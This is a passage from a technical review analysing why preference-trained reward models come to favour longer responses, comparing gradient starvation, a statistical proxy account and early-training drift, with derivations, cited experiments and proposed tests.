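Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs, $\tfrac{c}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^2$, where $\hat y_i$ is the network's output on example $i$. If the network is large enough to set its output on each training example separately, the minimum satisfies

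$$c\,m_i = 1-\sigma(m_i)$$

for every example. The strengths have dropped out and no example's margin depends on another's. All the margins end up equal, at about 1.63 when $c = 0.1$. The response to feature $j$ becomes this common margin times $\sum_i u_{ij}$, which measures how consistently the feature agrees with the labels. Making feature 1 stronger then has no effect on feature 2.

A network can lower its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Informally, the penalty works by discouraging the first option, which also raises the outputs on all the other examples with that feature.

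The main test was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A random 25% of the labels are flipped, and the digits are coloured so that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training set, 80% in another, and only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, spectral decoupling gave 68.4%, and training on grey images gave 73.0%. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour. It scored 9.4% on coloured images with the digits removed, the same as the ordinary network, but it was much less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present.

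This result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. Colour agrees with the training labels about 85% of the time if the two training sets are equally large, and the digit's shape agrees 75% of the time. When they conflict, the best guess on the training data is to follow the colour. A statistically ideal classifier would therefore also fail on the test set, even without starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose their settings using the test data, as was done for the other methods in their comparison, and they say the results should be read only as a probe of how much control the penalty gives.

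In their experiment on celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 0.85% of the training photographs showed blond men. Hair colour is itself the correct answer, so the errors are harder to attribute to ordinary statistics. A modified penalty with four tuned constants raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy by three percentage points. A later section considers whether output penalties also help reward models.

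### Delayed features and lost features

Theorem 2 covers networks whose kernel stays fixed. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses ordinary training of a two-layer network with the logistic loss. Each input is a list of $d$ signs. The label depends on whether the first two signs differ, and the third sign is a shortcut that agrees with the label on a fraction $p$ of examples. Neither of the first two signs is informative on its own, so the shortcut is much easier to learn.

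At first both features grow at similar rates, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the network becomes confident in the shortcut, the residual weights of the examples it classifies correctly fall sharply, and the correct feature almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the share of exceptions, $1-p$, shrinks towards zero fast enough as $d$ grows, the trained network correctly classifies nearly all examples that fit the shortcut and misclassifies nearly all the exceptions. This happens even with enough data to learn the correct feature had the shortcut been absent.

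The outcome is different when the share of exceptions stays fixed. The shortcut then grows only until its typical margin is near $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because beyond that point the exceptions push back harder than the other examples push forward. In simulations with $d = 100$ and a sufficiently weak shortcut, several hidden units picked up the correct feature at around step 500, although the network never dropped the shortcut. In a simplified model with a single hidden unit, the correct feature grows at the rate

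$$2p(1-p)\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The factor $2p(1-p)$ is the average residual weight of a network that predicts from the shortcut alone. The logarithm appears because both features share one output weight in the simplified model, so it may not appear in other networks. In this model, the correct feature always overtakes the shortcut eventually.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also found that a feature was learned late rather than lost permanently. On a version of Colored MNIST, their network learned colour quickly, and the digit became dominant later in training. Adding random noise to the images prolonged the reliance on colour, and training on smaller batches reduced it. Their theory uses squared error and assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features, so it is not a theory of starvation,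 but the experiment suggests that a network's behaviour early in training does not necessarily show what it will eventually learn. Reward models may never get past that early stage, because most developers make only one pass through the data.

### How much one length cue starves a reward model

The mechanism applies to preference pairs with little change. Each row of $Y\Phi$ becomes the gradient of the score on the chosen response minus the gradient on the rejected one, and every label is +1. Starvation acts only through the residual weight, which *When Distance Distracts* (2025) calls the prediction error.

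As with a linear head, whatever the two responses share tends to cancel. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that more than 90% of the entries of a pair's gradient vector were near zero in direct preference optimization, compared with 4–20% in ordinary fine-tuning on single responses. The paper attributes this to the many tokens the two responses have in common. A reward model reads its score from the last token only, so its gradients may not cancel to the same degree, and nobody knows how strongly length and quality overlap in the resulting features.

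Suppose that length alone gives a pair a margin of 2. The pair's residual weight is then 0.12, down from 0.50 at the start of training, so the model learns about a quarter as much about quality from it. This is the intuitive case for starvation in reward models. However, a margin of 2 means the model gives the longer response an 88% chance of winning, and in real preference data the longer response wins much less often than that.

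A simple calculation gives the loss of signal for any length agreement $p$. Treat length as a sign, +1 if the chosen response is the longer one and −1 if it is the shorter one, and let the reward model use only this sign, with weight $w$. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when $\sigma(w) = p$. Pairs in which the longer response won make up a share $p$ of the data and have residual weight $1-p$. The remaining pairs make up a share $1-p$ and have residual weight $p$. The average is

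$$p(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p).$$

Suppose quality is another sign that agrees with the label on a share $a$ of the pairs, independently of whether length does. While the quality weight is still zero, the average push on it is $(2a-1)$ times the average residual weight, so it starts at $(2a-1)/2$. Learning length therefore reduces the push to a fraction $4p(1-p)$ of its initial size, whatever $a$ is.

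| Length agreement | Best length-only weight | Average residual weight | Push on quality compared with the start | Average residual weight if the length weight grew without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.7% (WebGPT) | 0.23 | 0.494 | 99% | 0.443 |
| 59.6% (Stack) | 0.39 | 0.482 | 96% | 0.404 |
| 63.1% (RLCD) | 0.54 | 0.466 | 93% | 0.369 |
| 95% (hypothetical) | 2.94 | 0.095 | 19% | 0.050 |

A single cue as weak as length in the three helpfulness datasets causes almost no gradient starvation. The last column shows that this holds even if the model temporarily trusts length far too much. With unlimited confidence in length, it would get 44.3% of the WebGPT pairs wrong, and each of those would have a residual weight of 1. By contrast, a cue with 95% agreement cuts the early gradient on quality to about a fifth.

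Even then, gradient starvation only delays the learning of quality. With independent signs, the log-odds that a response is the chosen one are the sum of a length term and a quality term, and the quality term is $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ whatever the value of $p$. The Bradley–Terry loss is therefore lowest when quality has its full weight, and a linear head on these two features will reach that weight if training lasts long enough.

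The independence assumption somewhat understates how much the push on quality falls. If better responses also tend to be longer, the pairs in which quality agrees with the label are disproportionately those that length already predicts correctly. Suppose quality agrees with the label 70% of the time and the signs of quality and length have a correlation of 0.3 within pairs. The push on quality then falls by 9% on WebGPT and 24% on RLCD, instead of 1% and 7%. The additional reduction is not a fault of training, because an ideal predictor would also give quality less weight when length carries some of the same information.

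### Three ways to rescue the explanation

*DynaCF* (2026) lists formatting, verbosity, confidence markers and template-like phrases as other easy cues that reward models use as shortcuts. Together, these cues might classify pairs much better than length does. If they are independent and each agrees with the label as often as length does on RLCD, about a dozen would halve the average residual weight. If each is as weak as length on WebGPT, halving it would take roughly 65, and ten would reduce it only to 0.44. Real cues overlap (a verbose answer is also long), so the true numbers would be higher.

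Calibration also limits how far the average residual weight can fall, whatever combination of cues a reward model uses. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated and it ranks a share $A$ of new pairs correctly, its average residual weight on those pairs is at least $1-A$, because a pair on which it has confidence $P \ge \tfrac12$ has an expected residual weight of $2P(1-P)$, which is never less than $1-P$. The held-out accuracies of Singhal and colleagues' reward models give lower limits of 0.385, 0.30 and 0.20 for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. In a single pass through the data, every pair is new when the model first learns from it, so if these models are calibrated, they still had at least 77%, 60% and 40% of the initial residual weight at the end of training. This leaves some room for starvation on RLCD but little on WebGPT. A later section covers the margins that reward models reach during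 training, which are a better guide than these limits.

The second way to defend the explanation is to consider how much longer one response is, not only which one is longer. A response three times as long as its rival may win far more often than one that is a few words longer. Suppose that the longer response wins 80% of the time in the fifth of WebGPT pairs with the largest length gaps, and 49.6% of the time in the rest, which gives the same overall agreement of 55.7%. The average residual weight is then 0.464, still close to one half. Starvation would be noticeable only within that fifth, where the residual weight falls to 0.32. Starvation would matter more if those pairs also had the clearest differences in quality.

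*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes a related argument about direct preference optimization (DPO). It finds that DPO is more sensitive to pairs with large differences in length and therefore tends to put length ahead of more important preferences. DPO scores a response by summing log-probabilities over its tokens, so length directly affects the score. A reward model does not sum over tokens, so applying the argument to reward models would require further evidence.

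Memorisation is the third way, and the only one that works with a very weak cue. The calculation above assumes that the pairs in which the shorter response won keep contributing to the gradient because length cannot explain them. A large network can memorise them instead. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied a linear classifier with a reliable but slowly learned core feature, a quickly learned shortcut that was right on 90% of the training examples, and random features unique to each example. Without the random features, the classifier learned the shortcut first and then the core feature, which it needed to get the exceptions right. With them, it memorised the exceptions, reached zero training loss and never switched to the core feature. Their theorem requires the shortcut to agree with the label on only slightly more than 50.1% of the training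 examples, which length does in all three datasets.

However, the theorem describes a classifier that has fitted every training example perfectly, with a very large number of examples and even the weakest penalty. Reward models trained on each pair only once cannot memorise it before they learn from it. Memorisation could explain reliance on length in reward models trained for many passes. If so, additional passes should increase that reliance, whereas in Bayat and colleagues' setting without memorisation, additional training reduces reliance on the shortcut.

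There appears to be no published test of gradient starvation in reward models. Recent papers on language models use the term for other things. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses it to mean that gradients point mostly along directions of high curvature, which the paper associates with syntax. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) uses it to mean that frequent, easy tokens produce much larger gradients than rare ones and use up the training effort. That is nearly the reverse of Pezeshki and colleagues' mechanism, in which examples the network has already learned produce the small gradients.

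A researcher could test this directly and fairly easily by training reward models on three equally large sets drawn from one pool of preference pairs. Length would agree with the preference label in 50%, 63% and 95% of pairs, respectively, and quality would be equally predictive in each set. The researcher would record the residual weights and the accuracy on pairs of equal length. If starvation by length is the cause, the models should initially learn quality at about 93% of the normal speed in the 63% set and 19% in the 95% set. Much slower learning in the 63% set would need a different explanation.

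## The statistical account, in which length stands in for quality read with error

Simplicity bias and gradient starvation both explain why training would give length more weight than the data justify. In the statistical account, the data may justify relying on length, because length may have a positive weight even at the exact minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss over unlimited pairs. Explaining that reliance would then not require any bias from gradient training.

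Moya and colleagues worked out this view for direct preference optimization. They assume that the log-probabilities of responses are linear in fixed features, which makes training logistic regression. A reward model with a linear head on fixed features is a special case where the starting weights are zero and $\beta$, which controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point, is 1. The formulas below are for that case.

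### The best fit when margins are small

Let $\Delta$ be the vector of feature differences in a pair, chosen minus rejected, and $w$ the weights, so that the margin is $w^\top\Delta$. At the best weights, the average gradient over all pairs is zero. That equation has no general closed-form solution, so Moya and colleagues replace the sigmoid with a straight line near zero, which turns the residual weight into $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14 w^\top\Delta$. The average gradient becomes

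$$-\tfrac12\,\mu + \tfrac14\,\Sigma w, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta],\quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top],$$

and it is zero at $w^* = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Here $\mu$ contains the average lead of chosen over rejected responses on each feature, and $\Sigma$ records how large the differences are and how they go together.

The straight line is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1 and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. At larger margins the formula gives weights that are too small. Moya and colleagues correct this by multiplying all the weights by the same factor, which leaves the relative weights of length and quality unchanged.

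For one core feature $c$ and one shortcut $s$, such as quality and length, the weight on the shortcut is

$$w_s^* = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

Moya and colleagues call the part with $\mu_s$ mean spurious bias. If chosen responses are longer on average, this part gives length a positive weight. They call the part with $\mu_c$ correlation leakage because it depends on the correlation between the shortcut and the core feature.

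When length and quality are positively correlated, the leakage term in the weight on length is negative, although its name suggests that length picks up some of the credit for quality. If $\Sigma_{cc} = \Sigma_{ss} = 1$, $\Sigma_{cs} = 0.5$, and chosen responses lead on average by 0.2 on quality and by nothing on length, the weight on length is −0.27. Better responses are usually longer, so if the chosen responses are better but no longer than the rejected ones, the labels must favour brevity among equally good responses. Leakage alone would therefore make reward models penalise length, and they would prefer long answers only if the mean difference in length were large enough to outweigh it.

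Theorem 4.1 in Moya and colleagues' paper states that if $\Sigma$ is invertible and either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ is not zero, the best weight on the shortcut is "generically" not zero. If so, more data of the same kind will not remove it. They split a trained model's shortfall in deployment into two terms. One comes from having a finite sample and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. The other is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the deployment data, and it does not depend on the sample size. This prediction differs from the one suggested by Paren's two-feature experiments, in which reliance on the worse feature disappeared with enough examples.

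A weight on length does harm only if the relation between length and quality changes after training, and otherwise it may help. Reinforcement learning tends to break that relation, because the chatbot moves towards whatever raises its score. In Singhal and colleagues' study, some chatbots' answers more than doubled in length, and these had probably left the range in which length was a fair guide to quality.

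Like other results about logistic regression, the theory applies directly only to a linear head on a frozen language model. It also requires the hidden state to separate into core features and shortcuts, which Moya and colleagues describe as an idealisation for analysis. Finally, it describes the end of training on unlimited data, which a single pass through a finite dataset may not reach.

### When the two channels cancel

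The theorem holds "generically", meaning that a random choice of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would never be one of its exceptions. But $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are not independent choices. The annotators' labels determine which response in each pair is the chosen one, and therefore determine $\mu$.

Suppose that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model on core features alone, and that the reward model sees those features exactly. Let $D$ be the feature difference between responses A and B before anyone has labelled them, and let annotators choose A with probability $\sigma(v^\top D)$, where $v$ has zeros for all shortcuts. Then $\Delta$ is $D$ if they choose A and $-D$ if they choose B, so its average for a given $D$ is

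$$\bigl(2\sigma(v^\top D) - 1\bigr)\,D \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,(v^\top D)\,D.$$

Averaging over all pairs gives $\mu = \tfrac12\Sigma v$, because changing the sign of $D$ does not change $DD^\top$. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$w^* = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\cdot\tfrac12\,\Sigma v = v,$$

so length gets a weight of exactly zero, however strongly it correlates with quality and however much longer the chosen responses are. In the numerical example, a lead of 0.2 on quality implies a lead of 0.1 on length, and with those values the two channels cancel.

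This result holds without the straight-line approximation. The Bradley–Terry loss has the correct form for these labels, so its exact minimum over unlimited pairs is also $v$.

The paper's appendix is consistent with this derivation. In the proof of Theorem 4.1, Moya and colleagues note that the shortcut's weight can vanish only if the two parts cancel exactly, and they set that case aside because it has measure zero. But the parts always cancel when labels follow a Bradley–Terry model that depends only on core features. Their assumption that changing a shortcut alone would not change annotators' preferences can naturally be read to mean that labels depend only on core features in this way. The theorem is mathematically correct, but it does not establish that length gains weight whenever it correlates with quality.

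The simulations by Moya and colleagues are consistent with this. In one, they drew feature differences with an arbitrary mean and covariance, without modeling the annotator, and the shortcut weights rose to roughly the size the formula predicts. In another, the simulated annotators used the shortcuts, so the correct shortcut weights were nonzero. In the version where annotators used only core features, which were correlated with the shortcuts, the shortcut weights rose above the predicted size, then fell, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to margins too large for the approximation. The exact optimum for unlimited data is zero in this case, so unfinished training and sampling error from using only 10,000 pairs are likelier reasons for the remaining weight.

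Length can therefore gain lasting weight only if one of the derivation's assumptions fails. Annotators may prefer longer answers at equal quality, in which case length predicts the labels even after accounting for quality. Or the data may never separate length from quality. Moya and colleagues construct a five-item example in which the shortcut always changes together with one core feature. Training that starts from zero weights then splits the weight equally between the two, and we cannot distinguish their effects by adding more data of that kind. Real preference data contain plenty of good short answers and bad long ones, so this case is less relevant to length.

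Limits on the size of the weights are another possible cause of shortcuts. When the weight vector cannot grow freely, spreading it over several features that agree gives a larger margin than putting it all on one, so shortcuts become useful even if the core features are fully visible. Moya and colleagues ran a simulation with such a limit, labels that depended only on core features, and a spurious correlation of 0.75. When they reversed the shortcuts in the test data, accuracy levelled off just below 50%, even with 50,000 training pairs. With normally distributed features of equal variance, the best weights within the limit never give a shortcut more than 0.75 times the weight of its core feature. That would keep accuracy above 50%, so something else in the simulation must contribute.

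### Quality read with error

The most plausible failure in reward models is that the network measures quality with error. Suppose that, within pairs of responses, the differences in quality and in length each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The labels depend only on quality, but the reward model receives the exact length and a measure of quality with independent noise of variance $\nu$.

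The linearised optimum is now proportional to the best linear prediction of true quality from the two readings. The readings have variances $1+\nu$ and 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and their covariances with true quality are 1 and 0.5. Solving the two equations gives

$$w_{\text{quality}} = \frac{0.75}{0.75+\nu}, \qquad w_{\text{length}} = \frac{0.5\,\nu}{0.75+\nu}.$$

| Noise variance | Weight on observed quality | Weight on length | Correlation of the score with length |
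|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

Length gains weight because errors in reading quality don't affect how length relates to quality. If a long answer looks mediocre to a reward model that often misjudges quality, it is probably somewhat better than it looks. The weights on length and on the quality reading are equal at a noise variance of 1.5, and as the noise grows without limit, the model approaches scoring by length alone. With normally distributed features, the ratio of the two weights is the same for the exact Bradley–Terry loss.

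Each row of the table gives the best possible linear predictor for its inputs, but the last two would fail the test that Fein and colleagues used. Padding an answer increases its length without changing its quality, and the model with noise variance 3 would add 0.40 to the score for each extra unit of length. A preference for padded answers is therefore not evidence of a fault in training, because even a perfectly trained model would have it if its measure of quality were noisy.

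An experiment by Moya and colleagues fits this description, though they present it as a test of whether their linear results carry over to neural networks. Each simulated response has a hidden quality value, which determines the labels. Ten core features equal that value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and eleven shortcut features follow it with much less noise. A fixed random network scrambles all of these features before the reward model sees them. When the researchers reversed the shortcuts, the trained network ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly, and training on up to 128,000 pairs did not help. An ideal predictor for the training data would also rely mostly on the shortcuts, because they measure quality more precisely.

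Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that reward models read quality poorly wherever assessing it takes reasoning. In mathematics, they expect a Bradley–Terry reward model to struggle with whether the answer is correct, which needs step-by-step checking, and to rely on how detailed the solution is. They did not measure this, but they did test models that write a critique of two responses before choosing one. On a set of human-labelled pairs, 26% to 44% of the correct choices by the three models they single out came with a critique that did not match the human one. Judging quality is evidently hard even for models that reason in writing, although a critique can differ from an annotator's without being wrong. A more direct example of a very noisy reading is the oldest reward model in Fein and colleagues' study, which could not tell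 right from wrong arithmetic answers.

The statistical account predicts that reward models built on more capable language models will rely less on length when trained on the same preference pairs, because they judge quality more accurately. Comparisons between published reward models cannot test this, since the developers of the newer ones also curated their training data to discourage verbosity.

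### Why noisy labels have a different effect

Errors in the network's reading of quality affect the weight on length differently from errors in the labels. Suppose that annotators see quality perfectly and mislabel a random fraction $f$ of the pairs. This multiplies $\mu$ by $1-2f$ and leaves $\Sigma$ unchanged, so every weight shrinks by the same factor, and length gains no weight if it had none with correct labels. If a third of the labels are wrong, the weights fall to a third of their size, but the model ranks responses in the same order. Collecting more pairs or more votes per pair makes up for noisy labels, but neither reduces the error with which the network reads quality.

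Both kinds of noise together can produce the pattern that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, where length barely predicted the labels but strongly predicted the scores. If the correlation between quality and length stays at 0.5, the noise in the reading of quality has variance 1.67, and 33% of the labels are flipped at random, then the longer response is chosen in 55.7% of pairs and the best predictor's scores have a correlation of 0.72 with length. Both figures match those on WebGPT, but the two noise settings were chosen to produce them, and the real correlation of 0.72 comes from generated responses instead of the dataset's pairs. The predictor agrees with the labels on 58% of new pairs, compared with 61.5% for the actual reward model. The pattern therefore does not require a reward model that detects only length, as in the earlier example, because one that also reads quality with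 error can produce it.

Unlike random errors, systematic errors in the labels, such as a shared preference for longer answers, do not average out. Annotators might favour length for the same reason the reward model in the table does. Someone with two minutes to compare two explanations of a tax rule cannot check either properly, so they might reasonably guess that the longer one took more care. The reward model then correctly predicts what annotators choose, which differs from what they would choose with more time.

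### Prompts that call for longer answers

The account so far assumes that length does not itself improve a response. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that this depends on the prompt. They suggest that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants a longer answer, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct one. A reward model that gave no weight to length would score responses to the first kind of prompt incorrectly.

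One study compared four ways of training reward models on WebGPT, all starting from the language model Vicuna-7B. The first was ordinary training. The next two were existing remedies that suppress the influence of length on every prompt, one by changing the training data and the other, Odin, by changing the model. The fourth was the study's own method, in which separate heads score quality and length, and another head reads the prompt and sets how much the length score counts.

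| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of the score with length | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Changed data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Prompt-dependent | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Suppressing length lowered accuracy by three to four points, so length does carry information about the labels that the rest of the model did not supply. The statistical account predicts this, but accuracy against the labels cannot show whether length was legitimately useful, stood in for quality that the model could not read, or reflected annotator bias. Letting length depend on the prompt added only one point. The two groups of pairs are also weak evidence for a claim about prompts, since Bu and colleagues formed them from the relative lengths of the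 chosen and rejected responses. The ordinary model's error rate of 64% on "neutral" pairs, which is worse than guessing, suggests that the shorter response often won in that group.

Their results after reinforcement learning are somewhat better evidence, because they do not depend on the WebGPT labels. GPT-4o, a language model acting as judge, compared chatbots trained against each reward model with the chatbot trained against the ordinary one. On length-sensitive prompts, the chatbot from the changed data won 20% of comparisons and lost 56%. On neutral prompts it won 30% and lost 34%. GPT-4o may favor long answers, and this chatbot's averaged only 125 tokens, compared with 261 for the ordinary one. However, the chatbot from the prompt-dependent model won more often than it lost on both kinds of prompt, although its answers were also shorter than the ordinary one's (228 tokens), so length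 alone does not explain GPT-4o's judgments.

If the right weight on length varies between prompts, a reward model that can learn only one weight will be wrong on most prompts. Suppose length deserves a weight of 0.5 on 60% of prompts and none on the rest, and that lengths vary equally in both groups. In the linearised theory, the best single weight is 0.3, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Wang and colleagues make a similar point without the arithmetic. A label does not record which property decided the comparison, so if many of the better responses in a dataset are detailed, training may reward detail on pairs where it is irrelevant. In principle, fine-tuning a whole language model lets the weight depend on the prompt, but the ordinary model in the table evidently did not learn that dependence well.

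Bu and colleagues also report that, in preliminary experiments, length exploitation did not appear in every model and dataset, and seems to depend on the combination of data, training method and architecture. Dependence on architecture is compatible with the statistical account, since some networks estimate quality more accurately than others. Dependence on training method is harder to explain this way, unless the method changes what the network can detect.

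### Comparing a reward model with the best predictor

A trained reward model should rely on length as much as the best possible predictor with the same inputs if the statistical account is complete, and more if simplicity bias or unfinished training also contributes. Hermann and colleagues made this comparison for networks on synthetic features and approximated it for photographs.

The comparison is feasible with real preference data for a linear head on a frozen language model. A researcher would store the hidden states for a very large number of pairs and fit a logistic regression to convergence, choosing the regularisation strength on held-out pairs. They would then train a second head with a single pass and a typical learning rate, and measure how much each head's score changes when someone pads an answer. Equal changes would mean that the information in the hidden states accounts for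 the reliance on length. If the second head's score changed more, that would suggest the training contributes to this reliance.

When training also changes the layers underneath, it is less clear what "the same inputs" means. The real input is the text, and the text of the answer about four pens contains everything needed to see that fourteen dollars is wrong. A predictor with unlimited computing power would judge such an answer's correctness without error and would not need length as a stand-in. By that standard, nearly any reward model relies on length too much, but the excess could come from simplicity bias or just from a network too small to do the checking. A fairer baseline is the best the same network can do, which a researcher could approximate by training it on far more pairs from the same source. If reliance on length stayed constant as the number of pairs grew, that would favour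 the statistical account. A steady fall would mean that the smaller training set had left quality partly unlearned, as simplicity bias predicts.

Neither of the two closest studies makes this comparison on human preferences. Moya and colleagues compare trained weights with the calculated optimum, but only for linear models on synthetic data. Bu and colleagues plot reward models' sensitivity to length against the correlation between length and human ratings in four categories of questions from a public dataset. The ordinary reward model was more sensitive to length than their model in every category, and their model followed the differences between categories more closely. But the correlation between length and ratings is not the weight an optimal predictor would give to length, because it ignores the other information the predictor has about the response. Sensitivity and correlation are also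 on different scales, so the plot cannot show that the ordinary model relied on length too much.

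## Which cues grow fastest in the first steps of pairwise training

After a single pass through the data, a reward model's weights may still reflect the order in which it learned the features, not only the best fit to the labels. That order depends partly on the form of the Bradley–Terry update, which favours some cues from the first step, before any pair's gradient has shrunk or any feature has starved another.

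### The first step follows the average difference

For a linear head with all weights at zero, the average gradient reduces to $-\tfrac12\mu$, where $\mu$ is again the average lead of chosen over rejected responses on each feature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,\mu.$$

Moya and colleagues call this early-training drift. If chosen responses are longer on average, length gains weight immediately, even when its weight at the optimum is zero. In the earlier example where annotators cared only about quality, chosen responses led by 0.2 on quality and, as a result, by 0.1 on length. The weight on length would start growing half as fast as the weight on quality, and later steps would have to remove it.

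The weight on a common weak cue can also grow faster than the weight on a rare strong one. Suppose that length differs in every pair and agrees with 55.7% of the labels, as in WebGPT. Coded again as +1 or −1, its average is $0.557 - 0.443 = 0.114$. Suppose also that a quality cue appears in 5% of pairs and agrees with the label in 95% of those. Its average is $0.05 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 0.045$, so the weight on length grows about 2.5 times as fast at first.

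At the optimum the order is reversed. If the two cues are independent given the label, the best weight on each is the log-odds that it agrees with the label when it appears, which is 0.23 for length and 2.94 for the quality cue. How often a cue appears affects how fast its weight grows but not its final value. The table shows both weights under gradient descent on the full Bradley–Terry loss with a learning rate of 0.1.

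| Steps | Weight on length | Weight on the quality cue | Correlation of the margin with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 1.3 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 0.23 | 2.94 | 0.35 |

For about the first 100 steps, the model follows length whenever the two cues disagree, although the quality cue is right in 94% of those pairs. For comparison, one pass through WebGPT's 19,600 pairs in batches of 256 takes 77 steps. The learning rate here is arbitrary, and halving it would make each cue take twice as many steps to learn, but at any small learning rate length reaches half its final weight about 40 times sooner than the quality cue.

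The last column shows that unfinished training can also produce the WebGPT pattern of weak length agreement and strong length correlation. Here the model reads the quality cue perfectly, but the average residual weight is still close to one half after 100 steps.

Quality in real responses probably consists of many such cues, which makes the problem worse. Suppose there are 20 independent quality cues, each as rare and as reliable as the one above. After the first step, length has a weight of 0.114 and each quality cue 0.045 (in units of $\eta/2$), so at least three quality cues must point the same way to outweigh length. Only 7.5% of pairs contain three or more. The model now ranks about 59% of pairs correctly, while the best weights on the same features would rank 81% correctly.

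A cue also grows faster when the network represents it more strongly. If the hidden state encodes length three times as strongly as the quality cue, the gradient on length is three times larger and each unit of weight moves the score three times as far, so the effect of length on the score grows nine times faster. Early drift therefore depends on availability, which is also the basis of the simplicity-bias account, so the two explanations overlap.

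In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient also reaches the language model through the head's weights, so the first steps change the lower layers to move the representations of chosen responses further along the direction the head already uses. Once that direction mostly tracks length, further training could strengthen the length signal or add information about quality to it, and the first-step formula does not determine which.

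Long training could distinguish early drift from the statistical account. If drift is the cause, a reward model's reliance on length relative to other features should peak early and then fall. If length is a proxy for quality that the network cannot detect, that reliance should settle at a positive level. A researcher could test this by saving the reward model at regular intervals and comparing, for each saved model, the score gain from padding an answer with the gain from correcting it.

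### Common and rare cues in real preference data

The 5% cue is invented, but in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how often real cues occur and how strongly they affect choices. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a few interpretable features, on the difference between the text embeddings of the two responses in each pair. They then estimated how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

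Multiplying a cue's frequency by its effect on the win rate gives its approximate average difference, and hence its initial growth. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, two cues each lower the win rate by 14 percentage points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly occurs in 23% of pairs, and going along with violent or illegal requests occurs in 9%. If the features have similar scales, the penalty on the first cue initially grows 2.6 times as fast as the penalty on the second. Movva and colleagues separately warn that a model trained on these data may learn to avoid any expression of uncertainty.

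LMArena, which collects votes from users of a public chatbot comparison site, is a closer match to the invented example. Headings, lists and bold text occur in 45% of pairs and raise the win rate by 19 percentage points. Refusals occur in 16% of pairs and lower it by 31 points. Formatting has the smaller effect per pair, but its weight starts growing 1.7 times as fast as the weight on refusals because it occurs in more pairs.

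These figures provide little evidence about correctness. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. They also set the autoencoder to use four features per pair on average, which partly explains why the cues are rare.

Training experiments support the link between average differences and speed of learning. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, used direct preference optimization to teach Llama-2-7B personas such as agreeableness. Each persona had 500 statements to which the model should answer yes and 500 to which it should answer no. For persona $i$, let $b_i$ be the average hidden state over the yes statements minus the average over the no statements. Im and Li prove that when several personas are trained together, the first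 update is proportional to the average of the $b_i$. A persona therefore gains more from that update if its $b_i$ is large and points in a similar direction to the others.

They then trained pairs of personas together, and the loss fell faster for the persona that this formula favoured. This held both when they updated only the last layer with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and when they fine-tuned the whole model for one epoch. But each persona had its own training examples, whereas length and quality vary within the same preference pair. Im and Li did not test that case.

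Models trained on data other than preferences can also start with the difference in averages. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers first separate classes by simple statistics such as the mean and covariance, and use more complicated statistics only later, even if they were pretrained on ImageNet. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) explains that a single artificial neuron, the simplest case, first learns the difference between the class means. Its decision boundary then rotates towards the best one as it learns more of the data's structure.

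*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) found that networks early in training classify images of one class as another when the images are edited to match the other class's low-order statistics. Researchers call this early reliance on low-order statistics the distributional simplicity bias. Early drift in reward models is the first stage of this bias, applied to the difference between two responses.

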